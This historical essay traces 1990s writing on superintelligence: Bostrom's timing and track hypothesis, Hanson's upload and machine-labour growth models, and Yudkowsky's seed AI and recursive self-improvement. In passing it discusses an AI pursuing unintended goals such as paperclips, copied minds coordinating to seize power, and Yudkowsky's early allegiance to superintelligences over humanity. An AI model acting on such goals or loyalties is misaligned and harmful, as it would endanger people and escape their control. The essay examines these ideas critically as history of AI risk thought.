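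The breakthrough came through backpropagation, a method Bostrom had doubted. The algorithm compares a neural network's output with the right answer and adjusts every connection to reduce the error. Bostrom wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but scaled badly. In 2012, the year of his guess, three researchers at the University of Toronto used it to train a network of about 650,000 artificial neurons, which won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Bostrom had also asked where the right answers would come from outside a few specialised tasks. Developers of language models later found a simple source in existing text, by having the network predict each next word.

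Bostrom was right that machines would learn from large amounts of data instead of hand-written rules, and that more computing power would help. He mistakenly expected that engineers would first have to learn the method from the brain.

The final step, from human-level AI to superintelligence, takes up only a few paragraphs. Version 1.1 relies mainly on Good's feedback loop, in which AIs help to build better AIs. The later text adds a simpler argument without the loop. If a machine thinks as well as a person and hardware doubles in speed every 18 months, after a few doublings the same program will think many times faster than any person. Bostrom called this weak superintelligence. He also pointed out that an AI could copy another AI's skills instead of training for them.

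### Park benches and the track hypothesis

In the timing paper, Bostrom called the question of whether programmers could make a superintelligence safe "contentious" and did not discuss it further. In his comment for Hanson's 1998 panel, he considered what goals such a machine would have.

He began by separating three ideas that people confused under the word "singularity": extremely fast change, the creation of superintelligence, and a point beyond which nobody can predict anything. He accepted that the first two might happen together but doubted the third. He argued that if nothing after the singularity were predictable, nobody would have a reason to try to make it go well, because nobody could know what effect their efforts would have.

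Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would probably spread into space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He also expected it to have and keep the values its makers gave it, unless they made a serious mistake. He rejected the idea that any sufficiently intelligent being must rebel and choose a worthier goal. He thought this might be true of human psychology at most.

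His example was a superintelligence whose only purpose is to turn the universe's matter into as many park benches as possible. He found nothing implausible about such a mind, except that it was hard to imagine why anyone would build it.

This led to what Bostrom called the track hypothesis. If a few influential people decide what the first superintelligence will value, they are likely to choose from a small number of values, and for each value some arrangement of matter satisfies it best. If they choose pleasure, it is the arrangement that contains the most pleasure. Once the value is chosen, events follow a track that ends in that arrangement. Predicting the distant future would therefore require knowing who will build the machine and what they will want. He added that it might be very hard to calculate the best arrangement or to imagine living in it.

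The argument holds only if nobody makes a serious mistake. Bostrom stated this condition openly, but in only one sentence, and he didn't discuss how hard it would be to write a human value into a program. If that is very hard, a superintelligence could make park benches even though nobody chose that goal. By 2003 he had accepted this possibility. In a paper on the ethics of advanced AI, he replaced the benches with paperclips and described how well-meaning programmers could produce such a machine by accident.

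### Hanson and the economics of copied minds

Hanson had the most varied career of the three. A moderator introducing him at a later talk said he had spent nine years working on artificial intelligence, Bayesian statistics and hypertext publishing at Lockheed and NASA. He then took a doctorate in social science at Caltech, which he had already started when he wrote his first important essay on machine minds. He later held the Robert Wood Johnson fellowship at Berkeley.

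Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, supposed that AI would prove very hard. Computers might then match the brain's power long before anyone knew how to write a mind as a program. Neuroscientists might still learn how small parts of the brain behave, such as individual cells and synapses. They could then take a particular person's brain apart, record each piece and its connections, and run the whole thing on a computer. Hanson compared this to moving a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding how the program works. The result, called an upload, would behave like the person whose brain it came from.

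Some of the essay is playful. Hanson assumed that a brain at normal speed needs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which lies between Bostrom's two estimates. He calculated that, with very advanced miniature computers, an upload could live in a body 7 millimetres tall and think and move about 260 times faster than a human. It would use 16 watts and glow like Tinkerbell.

An upload could make a copy of itself that was ready to work at once, with no childhood or training to pay for. Hanson's example is a contract lawyer who doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to lend a copy of her the price of its computer and body. She agrees if the copy could repay the loan and still have a life worth living.

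As an invented example, suppose that contract lawyers earn $80,000 a year and this upload would consider life worthwhile on $6,000, including loan repayments. Copying her would be profitable at any wage above $6,000, because each copy would earn more than it needs. She and her lenders would keep making copies until competition had pushed the wage down to about that level. By then most lawyers would have lost their work, and a large share of those remaining would be copies of her. Only a few such uploads would be needed to cause this, as long as they couldn't agree to keep wages up.

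Hanson expected this to change what people value. Uploads willing to work hard for little pay would make the most copies, and the copies would share their attitudes, so most minds would soon be like them. Natural selection, which had become too slow to keep up with a changing society, would matter again.

He opposed a ban because he expected total wealth to rise. A person who owned shares could become richer as wages collapsed, and governments could tax uploads to compensate the losers. He also thought delay would make things worse. Computers would be cheaper by the time uploading arrived, so the first few uploads could fill nearly every job before anyone else had the chance.

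The essay is weakest on revolt. Hanson thought uploads who lived and traded among ordinary people would be no more likely to seize power than short people are to kill all the tall ones. But short people have little in common apart from their height, while a million copies of one person would share memories, tastes and ways of thinking, and Hanson himself expected some families of copies to be very loyal. The copies could therefore coordinate far more easily than any group he compared them with.

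Hanson's essay appeared in *Extropy*, the Extropy Institute's magazine. He thanked more than twenty people, including Moravec and Vinge, and noted that many of the discussions behind the essay had taken place on the Extropians list.

### A growth model written on a health fellowship

Hanson returned to the subject at Berkeley. On 30 September 1998, shortly after the debate on Vinge, he told the list that he had finally done "some formal economic analysis" of machine intelligence, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (Hanson 1998). He later changed one word of the title.

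Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, took a standard model of economic growth and made one important change to it. In slightly simplified notation, the model is:

Y = A × Lᵃ × Kᵇ × Mᶜ

Y is the economy's output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including education. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input. With a = 0.25, for instance, 1 per cent more labour raises output by about 0.25 per cent.

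Hanson instead let L = H + U, where H is human labour and U is the labour of machines that can do anything a human worker can. At first computers are too expensive for anyone to build machine workers, so U is zero. Ordinary computers make people more productive, so human wages rise as the economy grows. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until one earns no more than an ordinary computer. A human competing for the same jobs can't earn more than that either, so human wages then fall as fast as the price of computers.

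To find the effect on growth, Hanson derived an equation for an economy growing at a steady rate:

growth of output = (growth of A + a × growth of H + c × fall in computer prices) ÷ (1 − b − c)

He assumed that technology improves by 1 per cent a year, that the population grows by 1.5 per cent a year, and that computer prices halve every two years, a continuous rate of 34.7 per cent a year. Before machine workers, a = 0.25, b = 0.5 and c = 0.02, so growth is (1 + 0.375 + 0.69) ÷ 0.48, or 4.3 per cent a year. Once computers take over labour's role, a drops to 0 and c rises to 0.27. Growth is then (1 + 9.37) ÷ 0.23, or 45 per cent a year, and the economy would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

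In the equation, growth accelerates because the economy shifts from depending heavily on people, whose numbers grow slowly, to depending on machines, which become cheaper very quickly. The calculation does not require the machines to be cleverer than humans. In his panel comment a few weeks earlier, Hanson had argued that greater intelligence would raise output once without making it grow faster for ever. The model is consistent with this, because its growth comes from cheap copies.

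Hanson called his assumptions conservative, and in some respects they were. For example, general technology in the model doesn't improve faster when the economy speeds up. But the result depends heavily on how fast computer prices fall. If they halved every ten years instead of every two, the same equation would give growth of about 12.5 per cent after the change. An economy doubling every 18 months would need enormous amounts of energy and materials to keep improving computers at the old rate, and the model accounts for this only through a general assumption of diminishing returns.

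Hanson tested some of the other assumptions himself. The simple model assumes that machines become able to do every job at once, so he built a second one in which humans have a larger advantage in some jobs than in others, and computers take over the easiest first. The transition was still fast. If the human advantage in a fairly hard job was three times that in a fairly easy one, and output per person grew by 22 per cent a year, machines could go from a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years. He also considered jobs in which customers insist on being served by a human. If these kept a fifth of labour's original share, the economy would double every 27 months, and human wages would rise with it.

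In the model, people who own a steady share of the machines become rich even as wages fall, but those who have only their labour to sell do not, unless customers will pay extra for human work.

Hanson was less consistent about dates. In June 1998, *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) put the switch to fast growth about a century and a half away. In the growth paper he cited another of his projections from the same year, based on the long history of the world economy, in which output would start doubling every one to two years in about 2025. He stressed that this was very uncertain, and it had not happened by 2025, when world output was still growing by roughly 3 per cent a year. The missed date does not refute the growth model, which describes what follows once machines can replace workers and gives no date for that.

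The paper is also the clearest evidence of who funded any of this work. In a note on the first page, Hanson thanked the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation "for financial support". He didn't say the foundation had asked for a paper on intelligent machines, and it seems very unlikely that it had. Most likely he was thanking it for his salary. Even so, a health charity paid for at least part of the time in which he wrote one of the first formal models of an economy run by AI.

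### Sandberg's essays

Sandberg was probably paid for his doctoral research on memory, since Swedish doctoral students in the sciences usually received a salary or a grant. His superintelligence essays made little use of that research.

Sandberg's panel comment is about inequality. If new technology helps its first users get the next technology early too, small differences between groups could grow until one group dominated the world. Sandberg countered that trade, published research, imitation and anything else that spreads technology work against this. He used the example of mobile phones, which Swedes had nicknamed "the yuppie's teddy bear" in the 1980s, when almost only the rich had them, but which were ordinary by 1998. He argued that the outcome depends on whether inventions spread faster than new ones appear.

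He also asked how small a group could be and still keep advancing on its own. Complex projects need many kinds of specialist, so he guessed the minimum was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. He thought a single technology could give its owner unlimited power only if nobody else had any means of stopping it, and if the owner could detect and prevent every rival project and was willing to use force against desperate opponents. The United States had not managed this with nuclear weapons. He expected superintelligence to be similar, because competing groups and early prototypes would exist before anyone completed it.

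This is a useful list of conditions, but the conclusion is less secure because Sandberg, as he acknowledged, largely left out methods of increasing intelligence. Those methods might let a small group do without all those specialists.

Elsewhere he separated several meanings of the word "singularity", as Bostrom did. In one, humans turn into something beyond themselves. In another, progress speeds up to a peak and then slows. In a third, we can't see past a certain date. He worried most about the first, because people who believed in it tended to end discussions by saying that nothing about the future could be known. Hanson quoted this warning in his own comment, and Broderick repeated it at length in his.

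Sandberg's most technical essay of the period applied ordinary physics to planet-sized computers, a subject that list members often treated as magic. A signal travelling at the speed of light takes almost half a second to cross an object as wide as Jupiter, so distant parts of such a machine could not work closely together. A smaller machine would have shorter delays but be harder to cool.

### What the stipends bought

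A stipend for another subject mainly gave researchers time. This work required no equipment, but it took a few weeks or months of reading, calculating and writing by someone whose rent was already paid and whose supervisor or sponsor didn't object. A university place also gave access to a library and to journals, such as the neuroscience journals Bostrom cited, which would have been expensive for a private reader in 1997.

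Training also mattered, though it was not always the training the stipend paid for. Hanson could write his growth model because he had learned economics, and Bostrom's timing paper draws on his master's work in neuroscience. But neither had to convince an examiner or a funder that superintelligence was a proper subject.

They had to fit this work around their jobs, though, and left some of it unfinished. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that much of his timing paper could be rewritten, but he added a postscript instead. As a young philosopher, he had to put his effort into work that could get him hired. While he was a student, his work on selection effects appeared in *Mind*, one of the leading philosophy journals. The timing paper appeared in the much less prominent *International Journal of Futures Studies* and was unlikely to get him a job in a philosophy department.

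A stipend supported only its holder, so nobody in this group could hire a programmer to test Bostrom's ideas about learning or take on a student to extend Hanson's model. The money was also temporary, and when a fellowship or doctorate ended, it was up to the holder whether to keep writing about superintelligence.

Twenty-one years after his essay on uploads, Hanson, by then a professor of economics, asked for money to study AI itself. He applied to the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, with *Detailed Description of “AI as Software Broad Analysis”* (Hanson 2015). The budget included $24,048 for overheads, which the charity limited to 10 per cent of direct costs, so he must have been asking for at least $264,000.

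## What did self-taught writers and people with other jobs contribute?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, attended neither high school nor college, so he had no university stipend. He published his first essay on superintelligence at seventeen. He signed a message headed *SITE* (Yudkowsky, 2000) as a member of the Extropy Institute and a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation in California. Neither title was a job, since the Extropy Institute sold memberships and Foresight made people senior associates if they pledged a yearly donation.

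It is unclear who paid his living costs. His family probably did for much of the time, because he was a teenager until September 1999.

In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a September 1998 message to the Extropians list, he recalled borrowing Vinge's *True Names* from the library. When he reached the sentence about history arriving at a singularity, he decided at once to devote his life to it. He published the first result within months.

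### "Staring into the Singularity"

Yudkowsky (1996) told the list on 18 November, in a message headed *Sites*, that he had put up two web pages "of interest to all humans on the planet Earth". In one, "Staring into the Singularity", he tried to convince readers that they could not comprehend a mind smarter than a human one, and that discussing life after the singularity was therefore futile. He also proposed reaching the singularity as fast as possible as an interim meaning of life.

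The essay's best-known argument is about speed. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years because engineers spend two years working on each doubling. Once computers can do the engineers' work, each doubling still requires the same amount of thinking, but the computers think twice as fast after each one. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months. The times keep halving and add up to four years, so speed becomes infinite four years after machines match people.

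The version people were reading in 1998 has computers matching the brain around 2035. The blog post *Eliezer S Yudkowsky and Singularity* reprints the opening of another version, which gives the year as 2021.

The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion holds only if every part of the engineers' work speeds up along with their thinking. If each new chip also needs a fixed three months in a factory, the time per doubling shrinks towards three months and never falls below that. Computers would still become about sixteen times faster every year, but their speed would never become infinite.

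When Hanson challenged the argument in September 1998, Yudkowsky said he had meant it as an illustration of positive feedback. He agreed that the scenario was not plausible as it stood, since there was no reason to assume the doublings would continue forever. He still thought the scenario understated the case, because it left out any improvement in the quality of thought.

Ten years later he made a related concession in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He guessed that giving Intel's engineers much faster computers would hardly speed up their research, perhaps cutting the doubling time from eighteen months to seventeen. If he was right, computing speed was not what limited chip research while people were doing it. This doesn't refute the earlier essay, in which the engineers themselves run on the chips.

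The main idea on the other page he announced in 1996 was "Algernon's Law", which holds that any simple enhancement of the human mind must have an evolutionary disadvantage, or evolution would already have made it. Bostrom and Sandberg developed a similar principle in a 2009 paper on human enhancement. Yudkowsky also promised a practical guide to producing people with enhanced abilities, and in 1998 he was still claiming that this could be done "very easily" by giving more neurons to one part of the mind. He cited evidence he had personally witnessed, which nobody else could check, and no surgeon has since made anyone more intelligent this way.

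### What a seed AI is

Yudkowsky's main technical work of the period, "Coding a Transhuman AI", began as an answer to Max More's comment for the 1998 panel. More accepted that human-level AI would come but doubted that superhuman AI would quickly follow. He pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet their cognitive scientists had not used it to make anyone much smarter. Yudkowsky started listing the properties of an AI that would settle the question, then realised that the list needed its own page. Yudkowsky (1998) announced the page in *SITE* on 7 September, during the debate, and described it as half finished at 210 kilobytes, or perhaps 30,000 words.

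Yudkowsky's page *Coding a Transhuman AI* is about how to build a seed AI, his term for a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and redesigns itself until it is more intelligent. When he announced the second version in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, he defined a seed AI as an AI that "can understand and rewrite its own source code".

Yudkowsky planned to build the AI from what he called domdules, short for domain modules, each giving it a feel for one kind of subject. The most important was for computer code. People have a visual cortex, which lets them see a shape without working it out point by point, but they have nothing similar for programs. Yudkowsky thought an AI with a "codic cortex" would perceive its own code and notice errors as easily as a person notices a crooked picture.

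Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, a companion page, explained how one round of redesign would lead to another. He used three quantities:

- Power is the amount of computing hardware the AI can use.
- Efficiency is how much intelligence the program gets out of a given amount of power.
- Intelligence includes, among other things, the ability to improve programs.

Power stays roughly fixed in the short run. But a more intelligent AI can write better code for itself, which raises its efficiency and so makes it more intelligent on the same hardware. It can then improve its code again.

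How far an AI can improve by rewriting itself depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the first rewrite adds 10 points of ability and each gain allows another half as large. The AI gains 10 points, then 5, then 2.5, and never gains more than 20 in total. Yudkowsky called this a bottleneck. If each gain instead allows another 10 per cent larger, the twentieth rewrite adds 61 points and the total passes 570. He called the start of such growth the Transcend Point.

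He expected a seed AI to alternate between bottlenecks and sudden leaps, with hardly any slow, steady improvement. He argued that the gains either sustain one another or they don't, and that it would be a coincidence if they stayed balanced between the two. This is a good argument against smooth progress if the ratio between gains stays the same. But the easiest improvements may run out, as with Good's machines, and the important question is how far the AI would get before they did.

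Yudkowsky had no measurements that could answer this question. Fifteen years later, he was still asking it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, but in more economic language. He identified the key issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" and wrote that very little had been done to treat Good's argument formally.

### Where the bottleneck would be

Yudkowsky guessed that the last serious bottleneck would be architecture, meaning how a mind's parts fit together and what each is for. A compiler, the program that turns a programmer's text into instructions for a machine, shows why. A compiler that produces faster code can be run on itself to make a faster compiler. But the new one makes the same improvements as the old one, only sooner, so running it on itself again achieves nothing. Going further would require a new kind of improvement, and inventing one would take an understanding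 of compilers that the program lacks.

Yudkowsky expected that an AI would understand its own architecture well enough to design new abilities for itself before it reached human level. He also thought that a human-level AI would already be well beyond humans. As an illustration, he imagined Garry Kasparov with Deep Blue built into his mind. When Kasparov wondered how to get a queen onto a certain square, Deep Blue would examine a million moves in a fraction of a second.

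More's objection worried Yudkowsky. He acknowledged that all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, and that this might be because every mind gets stuck there. He replied that the brain doesn't redesign itself. Genes lay down its structure and evolution slowly changes the genes, so we can learn little from human history about a mind that can rewrite its own code. This reply weakens More's objection, but it also means Yudkowsky had no example of the process he was predicting.

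Hanson asked Yudkowsky what he based his conclusions on, if not on other cases of growing intelligence. Yudkowsky answered, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work", and gave his reasons. He acknowledged that he was guessing about where the first bottleneck would be and about architecture being the key.

His estimate of the hardware requirement was also a guess, with a thousandfold range. He thought that even a crude seed AI might need a hundred times the power of the human brain, or that one with human-level ability might need only a tenth of it. If the requirement fell at a certain point in that range, an AI could stay at human level for years until better computers became available, though he put the limit at ten years.

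Nobody, including Yudkowsky, had yet tried any of this. In June 1999 a subscriber asked whether he had started to build the AI. Yudkowsky replied that designing was "all well and good", but that he also had to make sure there would be an internet able to run it and programmers able to write it. When he released the second version of "Coding a Transhuman AI" in May 2000, he announced that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived", though he still had only a document.

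### Eurisko as a precedent

Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford around 1980, was the nearest thing to a working seed AI. Lenat gave it rules of thumb. One might recommend making a more specialised version of anything occasionally useful. Eurisko stored its rules in the same format as the things they applied to, such as the ships in a war game, so a rule for improving ships could also improve other rules, including those for finding new rules.

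According to *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a later appeal to programmers, EURISKO became champion at a war game and designed good integrated circuits. Yudkowsky was so impressed that he said in a panel comment that he would have put the chance of a singularity at 5 per cent when Lenat first ran it.

Yudkowsky had not read Lenat's own account of Eurisko when he wrote that. In December, Yudkowsky (1999) told the list in *EURISKO article obtained* that he had been looking for Lenat's paper on the program since he was about fourteen, and that someone had helped him get a copy. The paper had appeared in *Artificial Intelligence*, a leading journal that a computer science student could have found in the university library. Yudkowsky had used Eurisko as his main precedent for more than a year while relying on second-hand descriptions. He had still not seen its source code, which Lenat did not release.

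Lenat's account makes Eurisko a less impressive example of self-improvement, because he helped the program improve. In 1983 he claimed about 60 per cent of the credit for the war-game victory and gave the program the rest, since he had gone through its results every twelve hours or so and weeded out the bad ones.

Eurisko also stopped improving. Yudkowsky used this in 1998 as evidence for his bottleneck, since Eurisko could not program itself to handle new subjects. The site *Intelligence Explosion* quotes his later, blunter description, in which the program makes a few useful changes to itself before it "runs out of steam and flatlines". Eurisko shows that a program can usefully modify its own rules, but it provides no evidence about what happens beyond the bottleneck because it never got there.

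### Why he wanted to hurry

In 1998 Yudkowsky thought the singularity was good and people should bring it about quickly. In his panel comment, he warned readers that his first allegiance was to the singularity, not to humanity. He said he would side with the superintelligences if the two conflicted, though he didn't know whether they would improve humans or take them apart for their atoms.

He argued that if some things really are good, a superintelligence will be better than we are at discovering what they are and bringing them about. If nothing is good, it makes no difference what anyone does, so that possibility can be ignored when deciding how to act. He concluded that the best plan is to create greater intelligence and let it decide.

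He applied the same reasoning to the AI's design. He wrote that programmers should not give the AI any fixed goals, because the words in a goal can change their meaning. An instruction to serve humans is useless if the AI comes to count robots as humans. He proposed an "interim goal system" instead, in which the AI would begin with only the argument that some goal might turn out to be worth pursuing, and that it should therefore become intelligent enough to find out. If its reasoning went badly wrong, the argument would no longer hold, and the AI would stop because it had no reason to act.

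The weak step is assuming that a mind which discovers what is good will want to do it. Bostrom's comment for the same panel gives a direct counterexample, a superintelligence that cares only about park benches and could understand human ethics perfectly but still have no interest in it. Yudkowsky considered that morality might have no objective basis and admitted that in that case he "could be suicidally wrong", but he accepted the risk.

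Yudkowsky later changed his mind and, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, written at the Singularity Institute, set out to design a benevolent AI. His warning about the wording of goals has held up much better than his remedy. Researchers still struggle to specify a goal that a machine can't satisfy in some unwanted way, but few would now try to solve the problem by specifying no goal.

He also had a more practical reason to hurry. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) argued that nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out the human race and that AI had to arrive first, by 2010 and preferably by 2005. He wrote *The Singularitarian Principles* for people who shared this aim, and defined a Singularitarian as someone who thinks it desirable to create greater-than-human intelligence and "who works to that end". By 2010, no one had built a seed AI and there had been no nanotechnological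 war.

### Finney and the insects

Hal Finney worked as a programmer on PGP, an email encryption program. In July 1998 he sent the Extropians list a short argument about whether people could understand posthumans, and he reposted it for the September debate.

Many subscribers believed that posthumans would be as far above us as we are above insects, and concluded that we could know nothing about them. Finney replied that the comparison doesn't work as it stands, because insects probably don't understand anything. They have a built-in model of the world that guides their behaviour. The fair question is whether this model handles humans as well as it handles everything else insects encounter.

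He thought it often does. A butterfly keeps away from large animals, which amounts to a correct prediction about humans, since some of them try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches live off us very successfully. People might likewise predict some simple things about posthumans without being able to follow their thoughts.

This improves on the slogan because it replaces a vague question about understanding with one that has an answer. But Finney chose insects that had done well. The Rocky Mountain locust swarmed across the American plains in the 1870s and was extinct about thirty years later, probably because settlers had ploughed up the valleys where it laid its eggs. Its model of the world had worked until people did something no other animal had done. The analogy therefore suggests that our predictions about posthumans would be right about ordinary matters but could fail without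 warning on the matter that decides whether we survive.

### Porter's table of scenarios

In two paragraphs, Mitchell Porter, who wrote from Australia and whose occupation is unknown, proposed collecting every scenario for the singularity, including those in which it never happens, and finding the assumptions on which they differ. Each assumption becomes a question, which forms one axis of a table. Every scenario then has a cell, and an empty cell is a scenario that nobody has worked out.

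Porter did not fill in such a table. A small one, with two questions and some of the panel's members, would look like this:

| | People can predict a good deal about what follows | Most people can predict very little |
|---|---|---|
| Change comes suddenly | Bostrom | Vinge, Yudkowsky |
| Change comes gradually | Hanson, More | Chislenko |

Even this version is useful, because the table splits what seemed to be one large disagreement between Yudkowsky and Hanson into two. Bostrom agreed with Yudkowsky on one and with Hanson on the other.

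The difficulty is that ten questions with two possible answers each produce 1,024 cells, most of which would not interest readers. Vinge liked the idea but remarked that people who plan with scenarios often prefer three or four. Porter also wanted numerical models that would relate the difficulty of increasing intelligence to an entity's resources, though he warned that their results would be no better than their assumptions. At the end of the debate he joked that he had discovered what would really happen at the singularity by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin.

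### Chislenko, Broderick and McCluskey

Alexander Chislenko, whose job in 1998 is also unknown, asked why everyone was looking at computer speed. Forecasters had earlier been excited about population. In 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois fitted a curve to the world's population that reached infinity in November 2026, but population growth began to slow within about ten years. Forecasters turned next to energy use, which also slowed, and then to expansion into space, which they dropped in favour of computers before it had time to slow. Chislenko suspected that people pay most attention to a quantity just before it peaks, because its growth is most impressive then. To illustrate the problem with extrapolating growth, he recalled working out with his son when the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years.

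Computer speed has so far been a poor example of his rule, since it kept growing for decades after he wrote. He also argued that if programmers can model an insect's intelligence today, a computer a million times more powerful will only give them "a lot of very fast insects" unless they find better design methods. He was right that they needed better methods, but the neural networks that succeeded in the 2010s became more capable, not merely faster, as their developers used more computing power.

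Damien Broderick, the freelance writer on the panel, published *The Spike* in Australia in 1997. It was probably the first book for general readers about Vinge's singularity. Broderick collected what roboticists, nanotechnologists and mailing list subscribers had been saying and explained it to people who would never have joined such a list. Yudkowsky wondered how growing up with a copy in the house would affect his little brother. Broderick dated the spike to about 2050, or possibly as early as 2020, and correctly predicted that nothing so dramatic would happen within the next ten years.

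The title was also an attempt to rename the singularity, as was Peter McCluskey's panel comment. McCluskey complained that the mathematical term encouraged people with apocalyptic tendencies to expect one sudden jump, when they should expect growth that speeds up and later levels off. He proposed "the transcendence" or "the transcension". Vinge agreed that the suggestion of something becoming infinite was probably the greatest weakness of "singularity", but people kept using the word.

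### How much of this was new?

The idea of a machine that designs a better machine came from Good. Vinge had already anticipated Yudkowsky's claim that each round would be faster, writing in his 1993 essay that progress would probably include making still more intelligent entities "on a still-shorter time scale". Moravec had been estimating since the 1980s when computers would match the brain, and he had cheerfully described intelligent machines as humanity's children and heirs, so Yudkowsky's readiness to see humans replaced also had a respectable precedent. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, called self-improving software a dream of computer scientists since their field began.

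Yudkowsky changed the starting point of Good's intelligence explosion. Good's machine has to surpass every human at every intellectual task before the explosion can begin, whereas a seed AI can be worse than a human at nearly everything if it is good enough at redesigning itself. This makes the explosion easier to start and harder to see coming. Yudkowsky also described how the process could stall, which Good had not done in any detail. His distinction between optimising a program and understanding its architecture gave people something specific to argue about.

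Yudkowsky's 1999 plan was partly right about how programmers would build and use AI. He called source code the natural domain of AI and expected AI to spread first as a quiet assistant to programmers. Language models did become popular with programmers in the 2020s, and writing code was among their first widespread commercial uses. But he also denied that a mind could come from a few simple principles combined with a lot of hardware or knowledge, and he expected to need a great deal of brilliant, original design. Language models came from something close to the combination he had rejected, and they did not require anyone to design a "codic cortex", a module specialized for understanding code.

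The accelerating series in "Staring into the Singularity" also had a forerunner in the work of Ray Solomonoff, who likewise worked mostly without a university post. Solomonoff helped to found the mathematical theory of machine learning and attended the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave AI its name. From about 1970 he worked through Oxbridge Research, a one-man company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with occasional visits to universities. In a 1985 paper on the time scale of AI, he assumed that progress depends on the size of the research community, and that machines would one day join it in growing numbers as computing became cheaper. The machines would then make computing cheaper still. On these assumptions, progress becomes infinitely fast after a finite time, at what he called the "infinity point".

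Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list Solomonoff's paper, along with Good's and Vinge's, among the earlier discussions of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky may well not have known about Solomonoff's paper when he wrote his essay at seventeen. It had appeared in *Human Systems Management*, which a teenager without a university library was even less likely to come across than the journal that had published Lenat.

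## How was work without journals or referees criticised and corrected?

Yudkowsky put "Staring into the Singularity" on the web without needing anyone's approval or having its assumptions checked first. At an academic journal, an editor sends each manuscript to specialist referees, who are usually anonymous. The editor can refuse to publish it until the author has answered their criticisms. Most writing on superintelligence in the 1990s skipped this step. Anyone could criticise the work after it was published, and the author could revise it, argue back or ignore the criticism.

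### The channels

Criticism moved fastest on the Extropians list. On the afternoon of 11 September 1998, Yudkowsky and Hanson exchanged three messages in just over two hours. Subscribers also corrected each other's facts. Gregory Sullivan (1996), in *PREDICTION*, warned the list against naive extrapolation and pointed out that people were misquoting Moore's law, which originally had the number of elements on a chip doubling every 12 months, not every 18. He added that a 1961 article already contained many of the ideas behind the singularity. (He is not the Damien Sullivan of the 1998 panel.) The list's weakness was that nobody had to reply, so an author could leave a good objection unanswered.

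Authors could correct a web essay at any time, and the careful ones recorded when they did. Bostrom put the date of each revision at the top of his paper on prediction. Max More numbered his *Extropian Principles* like software and reached version 3.0 in 1998. One surviving copy links to version 2.6, so readers can compare the two and see what changed, which they couldn't learn from the version number alone.

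Writers sometimes revised an essay while they were still arguing about it. During the September debate, Yudkowsky told Hanson that he had just added a section on neural networks and evolutionary programming to "Coding a Transhuman AI". In the same message he mentioned another section, on the difference between analogies and simulation, which would have helped his case but wasn't available yet.

*Extropy* magazine had editors who could turn down a weak article. According to Goertzel, it had several thousand subscribers before it moved to the web in 1997. Its successor, *Extropy Online*, was open to contributions from anyone, and Chislenko (1998) announced that the editorial team would welcome readers' opinions, essays and reviews.

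The *Journal of Transhumanism* was the exception because it had referees. Referees are normally anonymous, so it is hard to say how strict these were. Few people could have judged an article on the singularity in 1998, and most of them probably knew one another from the Extropians list. *Robin Hanson's Non-Academic Publications With Abstracts* includes his June 1998 article from the journal's second volume. Hanson was an economist and knew what refereeing was like in his own field, but he may have classed the journal as non-academic because of its subject or standing rather than the quality of its checks.

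People also met in person, at the Extropy Institute's Extro conferences in 1994, 1995, 1997, 1999 and 2001, and at gatherings in California to which the Foresight Institute invited its senior associates. A question is harder to ignore in person than by e-mail, but readers who weren't there could learn from these conversations only if somebody wrote them down.

### One author, one concept

The debate of September 1998 was an attempt to use these channels for something closer to refereeing. Hanson explained that people had discussed the singularity in thousands of conversations, but these ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one claim for long. He therefore limited the debate to Vinge's concept of the singularity, with short comments from a panel, a reply from Vinge and two weeks of open discussion.

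In *Vinge Discussion will be 9/6-19*, Hanson (1998) arranged for Vinge and the commenters to receive every list message with "singularity" in its subject line. He also passed on Vinge's warning that his replies might be slow or brief because he had classes to teach.

Vinge's written replies changed stated positions more than the open discussion did. In earlier conversations, people had mostly doubted that machines could ever equal humans. This time, Vinge noticed, they objected most often to his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Hanson had argued that any mind with a human level of understanding could grasp higher levels at least in a general way. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He fell back on the milder claim that progress after the singularity would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier progress, although his intuition still favoured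 the strong version.

Vinge also told readers that Yudkowsky's comment had moved him, and that this was a reason for him to be careful. The comment presented the singularity as both good and nearly inevitable, and Vinge observed that many successful ideologies had combined these two claims, whether or not they were true.

In answering More, Vinge described how he might be wrong, a possibility he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Under this rule, the most that software can achieve rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each thousandfold increase in power would add the same amount to what software could do. Exponential progress in hardware would then produce slow, steady progress in software, and perhaps no superhuman machine. Vinge didn't claim the rule was true, and he admitted that he had given no way to measure the effectiveness of software.

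Vinge did suggest signs that readers could check. If programmers kept engineering large systems deterministically, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology, he thought the singularity was likely, and that in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in terms of animals. The neural networks that began to win contests in 2012 fit the second sign well, since their developers train them and often can't say exactly how they work.

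### Did growth follow the speed of processors?

In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, written after the open discussion had begun, Hanson (1998) accepted the milder wording about what people could know and said he thought the central issue was now timing. In his view, most thoughtful people would agree that our descendants might build superhuman machines sometime in the next billion years, whereas Vinge expected the machines within a few decades and thought they would transform the world within a few years after that.

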